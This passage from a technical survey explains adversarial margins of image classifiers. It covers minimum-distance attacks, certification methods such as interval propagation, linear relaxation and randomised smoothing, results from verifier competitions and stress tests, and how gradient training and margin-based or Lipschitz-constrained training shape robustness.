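Bounding the margin through the Lipschitz inequality is also computationally difficult. Virmaux and Scaman showed that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with two layers, a result cited in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026). Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that the Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks are hard even to approximate.

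These results concern the worst case, and the margin can be computed exactly for small networks. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* using mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation where some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it outputs zero. Fixing all these variables makes the network linear. For each rival class, the solver finds the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that makes the rival's logit at least as large as the correct class's, and the smallest of these perturbation sizes is the margin. But 50 units that could each be active or inactive allow up to $2^{50}$ combinations, about a quadrillion, and the solver may have to consider a large share of them.

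### Classifiers with a formula

The margin of a linear classifier has the exact formula given earlier, the smallest ratio of a logit gap to the norm of the weight difference. The margin also has a simple formula for nearest-prototype classifiers, which store example points, called prototypes, and give each input the class of the closest one.

Let $d_+$ be the distance from an input to the closest prototype of the correct class, and $d_-$ the distance to the closest prototype of any other class. Moving the input by $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the class cannot change while $r$ is below

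$$\frac{d_- - d_+}{2}.$$

For a nearest-prototype classifier, the hypothesis margin is half the difference between the input's distance to the nearest incorrect prototype and its distance to the nearest correct one. It is a lower bound on the true Euclidean margin. Suppose the correct prototype is at (0, 0), the only other one is at (4, 0), and the input is at (1, 2). The distances are 2.24 and 3.61, so the guaranteed radius is 0.68. The true margin is 1, because the boundary is the line halfway between the prototypes. With one prototype per class, the classifier is equivalent to a linear one, and the exact margin is the smallest value of $(d_j^2 - d_+^2)/(2\|w_j - w_+\|_2)$ over the rival prototypes $w_j$, where $d_j$ and $d_+$ are the input's distances to $w_j$ and to the correct prototype $w_+$. In this example, the formula gives $(13 - 5)/8 = 1$.

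These formulas are very quick to compute. Khan and colleagues report that certifying a whole test set with them takes about as long as certifying one CIFAR-10 image with randomised smoothing. However, prototype classifiers for photographs usually compare the outputs of a deep network instead of the images, so the formulas measure distance between those outputs. If the network has a Lipschitz constant $L$ over a large enough region, a guaranteed radius of $\varepsilon$ at its output becomes $\varepsilon/L$ at the image. In an unconstrained network, $L$ may be so large that this radius is too small to be useful.

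### Upper bounds from attacks

Minimum-distance attacks look for short perturbations that change the class, and most use gradients to choose a direction.

DeepFool approximates the network as linear around the current point, using the gap to each rival class and the gradient of that gap. It moves to the nearest boundary predicted by this approximation, then repeats the process from there. In the earlier example with logits $x^2$ and 1, the input $x = 3$ has a gap of 8 and a slope of 6, so the first step has length $8/6 \approx 1.33$ and reaches 1.67. The next two steps reach 1.13 and 1.008, close to the true boundary at 1. In practice, the attack overshoots slightly to make sure it crosses the boundary. Brau and colleagues say that DeepFool typically takes about three steps but is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation.

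In the cliff example, DeepFool's first step is as long as the first-order estimate, which is huge, so the attack lands far past the boundary and stops. The length of that step is a valid upper bound on the margin, but it is too loose to be useful.

Brau and colleagues instead search along the gradient direction for the first point where the classes tie. In the cliff example, this would recover the margin exactly, because there is only one line to search. With many input variables, the gradient may point towards a more distant part of the boundary. They bound the resulting error, but only for inputs within a certain distance of the boundary. That distance depends on the classifier's first and second derivatives, and they estimate it by experiment, so their guarantees for individual images depend on that estimate.

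The Carlini–Wagner attack balances two aims in one formula. It minimises

$$c\,\|\delta\| + \max(s(x+\delta),\, 0),$$

where $s$ is the score and $c$ sets the price of a longer perturbation. Suppose the score is 2 and falls by 4 per unit of distance. If $c$ is below 4, moving pays for itself until the score reaches zero, so the best perturbation has length 0.5. If $c$ is above 4, the best choice is not to move at all. The right range for $c$ therefore depends on the scale of the logits, and the attack has to try several values, which makes it slow. A faster method, Decoupling Direction and Norm, searches on a sphere around the input, shrinking the sphere after a success and enlarging it after a failure. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, steps towards a linearised boundary as DeepFool does, but also pulls each new point back towards the original input to keep the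 perturbation short.

A failed attack does not give a lower bound on the margin, because a stronger attack may succeed. Croce and Hein ran their set of attacks, AutoAttack, on 49 published deterministic defences. According to Khan and colleagues, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight of those.

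Comparisons between attacks have a similar limitation. *AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, compared more than 100 attack implementations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that only a few consistently did best. Because the true margins are unknown, it scores each attack against the shortest perturbations that any of them found. An attack with a perfect score could therefore miss a closer error that all the others also missed.

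### Lower bounds from certificates

A certificate has to cover every point in the ball. Interval propagation, the simplest method, follows the smallest and largest possible value of each unit through the network. Here is an example with one input $x$ and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 1 + x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

The correct class has a constant logit of 4, and the rival class has the logit $h_1 + h_2$. At $x = 0$ the logits are 4 and 2, so the score is 2. The score stays at 2 between −1 and 1 and equals $3 - |x|$ outside that range. It reaches zero at $x = \pm 3$, so the margin at $x = 0$ is 3.

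To certify a radius of 0.8, interval propagation goes through these steps:

1. The input lies between −0.8 and 0.8.
2. Both $1 + x$ and $1 - x$ therefore lie between 0.2 and 1.8. They are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
3. The rival's logit, the sum of the two, lies between 0.4 and 3.6.
4. The score is at least 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, so the class cannot change.

With a radius of 2, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 3, so interval propagation gives an upper bound of 6 on the rival's logit and the proof fails. No input reaches that bound, because $h_1$ equals 3 only at $x = 2$ and $h_2$ equals 3 only at $x = -2$. Interval propagation treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same input, so it can certify only radii below 1 here, a third of the margin.

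#### Linear relaxation and branching

Linear relaxation preserves this dependence. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines, so the bounds on each unit are linear functions of $x$. For a radius of 2, $1 + x$ runs from −1 to 3, and the line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph over that range gives $h_1 \le 0.75(x + 2)$. Similarly, $h_2 \le 0.75(2 - x)$. Adding the two bounds cancels $x$, so the rival's logit is at most 3. The score is therefore at least 1, which proves robustness at radius 2. The same argument works for every radius below 3, which is the full margin in this example.

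In larger networks, the lines usually give a somewhat loose bound. If it is too weak, a verifier can branch on a ReLU that might be active or inactive, treating the two cases separately. In each case that ReLU is exactly linear, so the bounds get tighter. In the example, branching on both units splits the range from −2 to 2 at −1 and 1. The lowest score is 2 in the middle piece and 1 in each outer piece. The verifier drops a case once it proves the score stays positive there, but the number of cases can still double with each ReLU it branches on. The verifier $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN combines branching with relaxations whose slopes it adjusts to get the best bound.

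Lipschitz certificates often require less computation, since one constant can be reused for many inputs. In the example, the Jacobian norm is never more than 1, so the Lipschitz inequality guarantees a radius of $2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, described earlier, classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it. It can certify very large networks because it only needs to run them. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correct class gets a share $p > 1/2$ of the votes, the voting classifier's prediction stays the same within an $\ell_2$ radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ around the input, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

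Brau and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not apply to the original network. For example, suppose a classifier with a single input is correct everywhere except between 0.01 and 0.011. At $x = 0$ its margin is 0.01. With noise of standard deviation 1, only about 0.04% of the noisy copies land in that interval, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about 3.35. The original network still misclassifies inputs in the interval, which lies well within this radius.

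The share $p$ must be estimated from samples, which also limits the radius. Even if the classifier labels 100,000 noisy copies and gets every one right, the largest radius that can be certified with 99.9% confidence is about $3.8\sigma$.

#### Bracketing the margin

An upper and a lower bound together bracket the margin. Suppose an attack on the two-unit network finds an error at $x = 3.2$:

| Method | Result at $x = 0$ |
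|---|---|
| Interval propagation | margin at least 1 |
| Lipschitz inequality | margin at least 1.41 |
| Linear relaxation | margin at least 3 |
| Attack | margin at most 3.2 |

With interval propagation, the margin could be anywhere from 1 to 3.2. Linear relaxation narrows that range to between 3 and 3.2. A verifier that always finishes could narrow it further by testing the midpoint, 3.1, where a proof would raise the lower end and a counterexample would reduce the upper end. For the ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, the range was much wider, with the upper end typically about 80 times the lower.

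### How flat scores mislead the estimates

Large, flat scores can make a network look robust by disabling the methods used to test it. The best-known case is defensive distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's softmax outputs. During training, this defence divides the logits by a number called the temperature, such as 100, and it removes the division afterwards.

When the logits are divided by 100 during training, the network needs a logit gap of about 460, instead of 4.6, to give the correct one of two classes a probability of 99%. When the division is removed after training, the probability of the wrong class falls to about $10^{-200}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to that probability, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. Dividing the logits by 100 again would restore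 the gradient without moving any decision boundary.

Distillation had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%. Khan and colleagues recount that the Carlini–Wagner attack then succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. It uses differences between logits instead of the softmax loss, so its gradient does not vanish when softmax saturates. The gradient can still vanish where the score itself is flat. This happens at $x = 0$ in the two-unit network, so a gradient-based attack that starts there has no direction to follow.

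Flat scores can also make estimates of lower bounds unreliable. CLEVER, introduced by Weng and colleagues in 2018, samples gradients at random points near an input, uses the largest gradients to estimate a local Lipschitz constant, and divides the score by that constant. The result is only an estimate of a lower bound on the margin, because the samples can miss the steepest places, although Brau and colleagues describe it as a lower bound.

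Goodfellow made this criticism in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). Consider a network that first rounds its inputs to a fine grid. Its score changes in steps, so the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point and the estimated margin is as large as the method allows, even if the next step down crosses the decision boundary. In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng and colleagues proposed replacing the rounding step with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. This helps if the evaluator knows which part of the network hides the gradients, but it doesn't help when the network has learned a sharp drop in the score, and the result is still an estimate.

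### What verifiers could do by 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track of the annual verification competition. In 2026, 13 tools competed and the regular track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. Some problems concern robustness, and others concern properties such as the safety of a controller.

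The winner, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, solved 3,164 of these problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear relaxation without branching, produced 544 proofs. It also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of branching may not explain the whole difference.

Whether a verifier can handle a network depends on more than the number of parameters. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. Some image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. On CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each, on a benchmark whose organisers had removed the easy problems. The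 two vision transformers that classified CIFAR-10 images had at most 76,000 parameters.

Verification can be slow even for networks trained to make it easier. Ladner and colleagues report tests of six such networks on 10,000 images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Across all six networks, the verifier ran out of time on 5% of the images. The table shows two networks for CIFAR-10, tested with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 2/255. The last column gives the possible range of robust accuracy, from the percentage of images proven robust to that percentage plus the timeouts.

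| Network | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

The ordinary version has more proofs, but the ranges overlap, so these results do not settle which network is more robust.

#### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers are programs and can contain errors. Ordinary benchmarks often can't reveal a false proof, because nobody knows the correct answer. Troxell and colleagues addressed this in May 2026 by building 225 problems designed to be robust. In one type, hidden units come in pairs that can each be inactive, but never both at once. A verifier that treats the units separately has to allow for that impossible case. Here are the results for five verifiers with a limit of 600 seconds per problem, leaving out network types that a verifier did not support:

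| Verifier | Supported problems | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN | 225 | 193 |
| NeuralSAT | 225 | 188 |
| PyRAT | 207 | 160 |
| Marabou | 168 | 122 |
| nnenum | 127 | 105 |

Different verifiers did best on different problems. PyRAT solved all 14 problems with paired units, while NeuralSAT solved six. But on 31 problems with radii just below a margin computed by mixed-integer programming, NeuralSAT solved 27 and PyRAT solved 19.

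At 0.999 times the exact margin, several verifiers wrongly reported that a network was not robust. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, the small rounding differences that a program ignores. A separate test, with radii just above the margin, uncovered a more dangerous bug. To prove robustness, a verifier has to rule out every rival class, but one program could return only its result for the last rival it checked. It could therefore declare a network robust after finding that an earlier rival could win. The developers have since fixed the bug.

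Rounding can also undermine a correct proof, because most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, while a computer runs it with rounded ones. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) note in *TORCHLEAN* that converting a network to another file format can also change what it computes, so a verifier may prove something about a slightly different network. Their system defines the network in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and checks other verifiers' certificates against that definition.

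In the stress tests, 22 of the 225 problems use polynomial networks. For these, Troxell and colleagues checked robustness by searching for a point on the decision boundary from 50 random starts, and they labelled a problem robust if the search found none. The search could have missed a boundary inside the ball, so some of these labels may be wrong.

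## What training does to the score and to the margin

The attacks and certificates in the previous section measure the margins of a trained network. Training determines these margins, but the usual training objective depends only on the gaps between logits and does not include distances in input space. A larger score can always improve this objective.

### Why the score keeps growing

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss of an input with score $s$ is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$. The loss is 0.69 at a score of 0, 0.0067 at a score of 5 and 0.000045 at a score of 10. Its slope, $-1/(1 + e^s)$, approaches zero as the score grows but is always negative, so a higher score always means a lower loss.

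Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the parameters (the weights and biases) a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Once the network classifies every training input correctly, multiplying all the logits by a constant above 1 lowers the loss on every one of those inputs. No finite weights therefore minimize the loss, and training can keep lowering it for as long as it runs.

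Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network without biases scales up its logits. In a three-layer network, doubling every weight multiplies each logit by $2^3 = 8$. A score of 5 becomes 40, and the loss falls from 0.0067 to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, but the decision boundaries don't move, as in the earlier scale example.

In such a network, the boundary depends only on the direction of the parameter vector, meaning the proportions between the parameters. Gradient descent changes both the direction and the length of this vector, but the margin after training depends only on the final direction.

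### The quantity that gradient descent maximises

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks where multiplying all parameters $\theta$ by $c$ multiplies the outputs by $c^L$. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks have this property if they have no biases after the first layer, and $L$ is then the number of layers. To remove the effect of scale, Lyu and Li divide the lowest score on the training set by the matching power of the parameter norm:

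$$\bar{s}(\theta) = \frac{\min_n s(x_n)}{\|\theta\|_2^L}.$$

They call this the normalized margin, but since it is a rescaled score, "normalised score" is clearer here. Their main theorem is about gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training input is correct, three things happen:

- The parameter norm grows without limit and the loss approaches zero.
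- A smoothed version of the normalised score never decreases, and it gets ever closer to the normalised score itself.
- The direction of the parameters approaches solutions that meet the first-order conditions for an optimum (the KKT conditions) of the problem "minimise $\frac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$ with every training score at least 1".

Lyu and Li prove a similar result for ordinary gradient descent, but only for smooth networks, which excludes ReLU. The norm grows as $(\log t)^{1/L}$, where $t$ is the training time, so the scores grow as $\log t$.

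The optimisation problem has the same form as the one an SVM solves. For a linear classifier through the origin, the parameter norm is $\|w\|_2$ and the normalised score is the distance from the closest training example to the boundary. In a deeper network, the norm combines the weights of all the layers, so the normalised score is no longer a distance in input space. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$. The choices $w = a = 1$ and $w = 10$, $a = 0.1$ give the same outputs and margins, but $\|\theta\|_2^2$ is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second, so the normalised score differs by a factor of about 50.

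If we rescale the parameters to length 1 and the score of the rescaled network has Lipschitz constant $\beta$, the margin of every training input is at least $\bar{s}/\beta$. Raising the normalised score $\bar{s}$ therefore raises this lower bound, provided $\beta$ does not rise as well.

Lyu and Li tested this on MNIST by training a convolutional network for up to 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). They measured the network at five stages, three of which are shown here. The scores are estimated from the loss, which is roughly $e^{-s}$ when the score $s$ is large, and the normalised scores are divided by the product of the layers' norms.

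| Epochs | Training loss | Lowest training score | Normalised score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | about 20 | 0.00006 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | about 270 | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | about 2,000 | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

Longer training made the network more robust. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, robust accuracy on test images rose from each stage to the next up to epoch 935, at least for $\ell_2$ perturbations larger than about 0.2. Between epochs 935 and 10,000, the lowest score rose about sevenfold and the normalised score 2.6-fold, but robust accuracy improved only marginally, or not at all, at some perturbation sizes. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's sensitivity was also changing.

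These networks were also trained with an unusual schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell, which helped increase the normalised score. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalised score reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs.

### Settings where training provably ends in a fragile network

In 2020 Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction of the parameters converges during training. Frei, Vardi and colleagues used this result, among others, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) to show that maximising the normalised score can lead to small margins even when large ones are possible.

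Their data consist of $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, each with one of two labels. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the clusters are far apart. Frei and colleagues use this separation to construct a two-layer ReLU network with one hidden unit per cluster. Each unit has a negative bias that keeps it inactive for all the other clusters. For nearly every input, changing the network's answer requires a perturbation longer than $\sqrt{d}/8$.

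If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, gradient flow converges to a network that classifies new examples well but changes its answer on almost all of them under a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. The gap between the margins that are possible and those that training achieves grows with the number of clusters. Adding hidden units does not help, since the theorem holds for any width.

We can see why in a simple case with 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, half of them with each label. Suppose each cluster is a single point and the centres are exactly perpendicular. Here are two networks that classify every point correctly:

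| Network | Normalised score | $\ell_2$ margin at each point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hidden units, one per cluster | 0.005 | 50 |
| 2 hidden units, one per label | 3.5 | 10 |

The normalised score is about 700 times higher for the network with the smaller margins. The first network needs a large negative bias in every unit, which adds to its parameter norm. The second needs no biases, but each of its units responds to 50 cluster directions at once. An attacker can therefore change the classification by moving the input by 1 along each of the 100 directions, a total distance of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Gradient flow may not reach exactly this two-unit network, but Frei and colleagues prove that the network it does reach is also sensitive to all the cluster directions. The same perturbation, up to its sign, works on almost every input.

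Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found a different cause that does not require training to run forever. Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. Its value is always zero, so the loss does not depend on the first-layer weights attached to it, and gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. An attacker can use that pixel to change the output.

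The same applies to any direction perpendicular to all the training data. Melamed and colleagues consider data on a linear subspace that leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions unused. In a network with $m$ hidden units, of which $k$ are active at a given input, the gradient in the unused directions has length at least $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$ with high probability. If $\ell$ is a fixed share of $d$ and enough units are active, a perturbation with length proportional to the score changes the class. Scores grow slowly during training, so in high dimensions this perturbation is much smaller than the input, whose length grows as $\sqrt{d}$.

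The constants in the theorem are large. If half the dimensions are unused and a quarter of the hidden units are active and favour the other class, the theorem guarantees a perturbation of at most 64 times the score. For a score of 5, that is 320, about the length of an input with 100,000 coordinates of size 1. The theorem is therefore of little use for MNIST, but the mechanism may still matter there, since 153 directions account for 95% of the variation in the images.

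Two simple remedies for this weakness are starting from smaller random weights, which makes the leftover weights smaller, and adding an $\ell_2$ penalty, which shrinks the weights at every step. In tests on MNIST images reduced to 32 directions, smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the distance to the boundary in the unused directions but made almost no difference within the data's subspace.

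Both theorems concern two-layer networks, and the result can depend on details of the architecture. Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow does find robust networks for some clustered data if a polynomial version of ReLU replaces the standard one, according to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026).

### Two neurons and two points

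Even when training leads to the best possible margin, it may take extremely long to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this for a network with one input and two hidden units,

$$f(x) = \max(w_1x + b_1,\, 0) - \max(w_2x + b_2,\, 0),$$

trained on two points, $x = -1$ with label −1 and $x = 1$ with label 1. The best boundary is at 0, which gives both points a margin of 1. The training loss is the average of $e^{-s}$, which behaves like cross-entropy when scores are large.

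After enough training, each unit is active at only one of the two points. The boundary is then at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting parameters and is nonzero for almost all of them. The denominator grows only as $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. The margin therefore falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to $1/\ln t$.

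Here is what their update rules give for starting weights $w_1 = 2.8$ and $w_2 = -0.2$, zero biases and a step size of 0.1:

| Steps | Lower of the two scores | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 9.2 | 0.88 |
| $10^9$ | 18.4 | 0.93 |
| $10^{17}$ | 36.8 | 0.97 |

In the first 1,000 steps, the score rises from 0.2 to 4.6 while the margin falls from 1 to 0.80. The biases start at zero, which puts the boundary in exactly the right place. But the point at −1 has the lower score and therefore the larger loss, so its unit's bias grows faster and pushes the boundary towards the other point. Once the two scores are about equal, the biases grow at the same rate, and their difference stays at about 1.3.

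From then on, the shortfall in the margin is about $1.3/(s + 1.5)$, where $s$ is the score, so halving the shortfall requires roughly doubling the score. The score grows as the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling it means roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from $10^9$ to $10^{18}$.

Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran 10,000 trials with a standard random initialisation, and 2,368 of them reached a low loss. In more than 10% of those 2,368, the numerator approaches a value of at least 1. In those runs, the denominator must reach about 100 to get within 0.01 of the best margin, which takes a number of steps more than 40 digits long.

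The result is less discouraging if a nearly optimal margin is good enough, since the margin in the table never falls much below 0.8. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, but they have not proved this. Methods that increase the step size as the loss falls provably converge faster for linear classifiers, but in nonlinear networks they risk overshooting and may not lead to the same solution.

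### How the boundary moves in image classifiers

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked margins during the training of real image classifiers. After every epoch, they used DeepFool to estimate the distance from each of 1,000 randomly chosen images to the decision boundary. The average distance was very small before training and jumped after the first epoch. It then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later, while accuracy kept improving. Training and test images had similar distances, and misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

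With adversarial training, in which attacked images made up half of each batch, the average distance fell only slightly on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and rose slightly on MNIST. On MNIST, the average $\ell_2$ distance was nearly twice that of the ordinary network. These results also rule out the explanation that the distance fell under ordinary training because the networks were too small to be both accurate and robust.

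DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distances, so some true distances may be smaller. The paper reports the same trend on CIFAR-10 but includes no graphs of it.

These results need not contradict Lyu and Li's finding that longer training improved robustness, because the two experiments cover different periods. Mickisch and colleagues focused on the first 40 epochs, while Lyu and Li started measuring when every training image was already classified correctly and the loss was below $10^{-10}$. The margin of the two-neuron network goes through both phases, falling early in training and then slowly recovering. It is unknown whether the same mechanism explains the early fall in image classifiers.

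An average margin can also hide opposite changes for individual images. Xu and colleagues later observed that robust training can push the boundary away from one image and towards another. They called this "conflicting dynamics" and designed a training method to deal with it.

### Training for a larger margin

#### Penalising the Jacobian

The simplest approach is to add a penalty on the network's sensitivity at the training inputs. A typical objective is the average over the training set of

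$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\,\|J(x)\|_F^2,$$

where $\|J(x)\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Doubling the logits quadruples the penalty, so the score no longer grows forever. Among networks with the same scores, the penalty favours those whose outputs change slowly near the training inputs.

Jacobian regularisation has no direct effect on how the network behaves farther from the training images. In the earlier cliff example, the penalty would be almost zero even though the boundary is very close. Sokolić and colleagues proposed the method on the basis of their margin bounds, but they measured its effect on accuracy, not on margins. Their experiments therefore support it as a way to improve generalisation but do not show that it moved the boundary away from the images.

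#### Using the estimated distance as a loss

Elsayed and colleagues put the first-order estimate of the distance directly into the objective. For a target distance $\gamma_0$, the loss for an input is

$$\sum_{j \neq y} \max\left(0,\; \gamma_0 - \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla(z_y - z_j)\|_*}\right),$$

or the largest of these terms instead of their sum. An input whose estimated distances all exceed $\gamma_0$ adds nothing to the loss. Elsayed and colleagues also apply the same loss to distances in the hidden layers.

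Computing the exact gradient of this loss requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, explain that Elsayed and colleagues therefore treat the denominator as a constant when they update the parameters. Each update is then computed to raise the score gap without accounting for the effect on the slope. Scaling up the logits would raise the gap without changing the distance.

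#### MMA training and DyART

MMA training, by Ding and colleagues, uses an attack to find a nearby point on the boundary. For correctly classified inputs, its objective is $\max(0,\, d_{\max} - \gamma(x, y))$, where $d_{\max}$ is the cap on margins mentioned earlier. Misclassified inputs get the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

Raising the score at the nearest boundary point, where it is zero, is enough to increase the margin. If an update raises the score there by a small amount $a$, and the score falls at a rate of $m$ per unit of distance as the input moves across the boundary, the boundary moves away from the original input by about $a/m$. In effect, MMA training is adversarial training with a different perturbation size for each input.

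DyART, by Xu and colleagues, includes the division by $m$, which makes its gradient of the margin more accurate. For a correctly classified input with margin $R$ below a cap, its margin loss is $\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R}$, which gives more weight to smaller margins. Above the cap, the loss is zero. DyART also replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth approximation that is never lower, so the distance to the resulting "soft" boundary never exceeds the true margin. Brooks and colleagues report that DyART improved on several earlier methods, including MMA training.

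#### A comparison of the components

Brooks and colleagues tested which parts of these methods matter. They started with a simplified version of Elsayed's loss, which uses only the strongest rival, and added parts of DyART to it. They used VGG-16 networks, CIFAR-10 and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255. APGD-CE is an attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and AutoAttack combines it with three others. The table gives the version of each method that did best against APGD-CE.

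| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, APGD-CE | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Elsayed's loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first and the exponential loss, $\lambda = 1000$ | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| Elsayed's loss with distances from the FAB attack | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
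| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

Against APGD-CE alone, the fourth method looks much better than DyART. But AutoAttack found adversarial examples for nearly all of the method's images, so almost none of them had a margin above 8/255. APGD-CE had missed many of these examples, perhaps because training had made the gradients less useful to it. Brooks and colleagues conclude that the initial period of ordinary training and the exponential loss both improve robustness, but almost all of their evidence for this comes from APGD-CE.

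The exponential shape may not explain even that improvement. DyART's usual settings are $\alpha = 3$ and a cap of 16/255, so an image at the boundary gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one just below the cap. When the exponential loss was added with the penalty weight $\lambda$ at its previous value of 25, accuracy against APGD-CE was 26.8%, slightly lower than without that loss. The big increase came only when $\lambda$ was raised to 1,000.

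Only DyART produced substantial robustness against AutoAttack, and it reduced ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART was more robust because its margin gradient is more accurate. This is plausible, given what Elsayed's update leaves out, but none of the other versions combined the FAB distances with the exponential loss and the larger penalty weight. The experiment therefore does not isolate the gradient's effect.

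### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

The methods above estimate margins during training, and their estimates can be wrong. Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training instead trains a network to have large guaranteed margins. It adds $\sqrt{2}\,c\,L$ to every rival's logit before computing the loss, where $c$ is the desired radius and $L$ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The correct class then stays ahead only if its logit originally exceeded every rival's by more than $\sqrt{2}\,c\,L$, which is the condition for a certified radius of $c$.

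For example, an input with a score of 3 in a network with $L = 2$ keeps a lead of 1.59 when $c = 0.5$. With $L = 6$, it is behind by 1.24. Multiplying all the logits by ten would also multiply $L$ by ten and leave the input behind by 12.4, so growing the weights can't solve the problem. The earlier measurements by Tsuzuku and colleagues showed that this kind of training also makes the guarantees much tighter.

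#### 1-Lipschitz networks

A stricter approach is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. Every input then has a margin of at least $s/\sqrt{2}$, so raising the score raises the guaranteed margin. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that when a network's constant is known, certifying an input takes only one run of the network.

Each layer must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and one way to ensure this is to use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes several ways to build them. The Cayley transform starts with any square matrix $W$, computes $A = W - W^\top$ and returns

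$$Q = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1},$$

which is always orthogonal. If $A$ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), for instance, $Q$ is a rotation by 90 degrees. Training adjusts $W$ freely, while the network uses $Q$.

ReLU also satisfies the limit, but it sets negative values to zero, so the signal can shrink from layer to layer and the network becomes less expressive. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort the values within small groups, an operation called GroupSort. It is nonlinear but only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of the vector.

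By the earlier inequality, limiting the sensitivity also limits the scores. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the scores of the two closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes can add up to at most $\sqrt{2} \times 3.61 \approx 5.1$.

#### Certified accuracy and its cost

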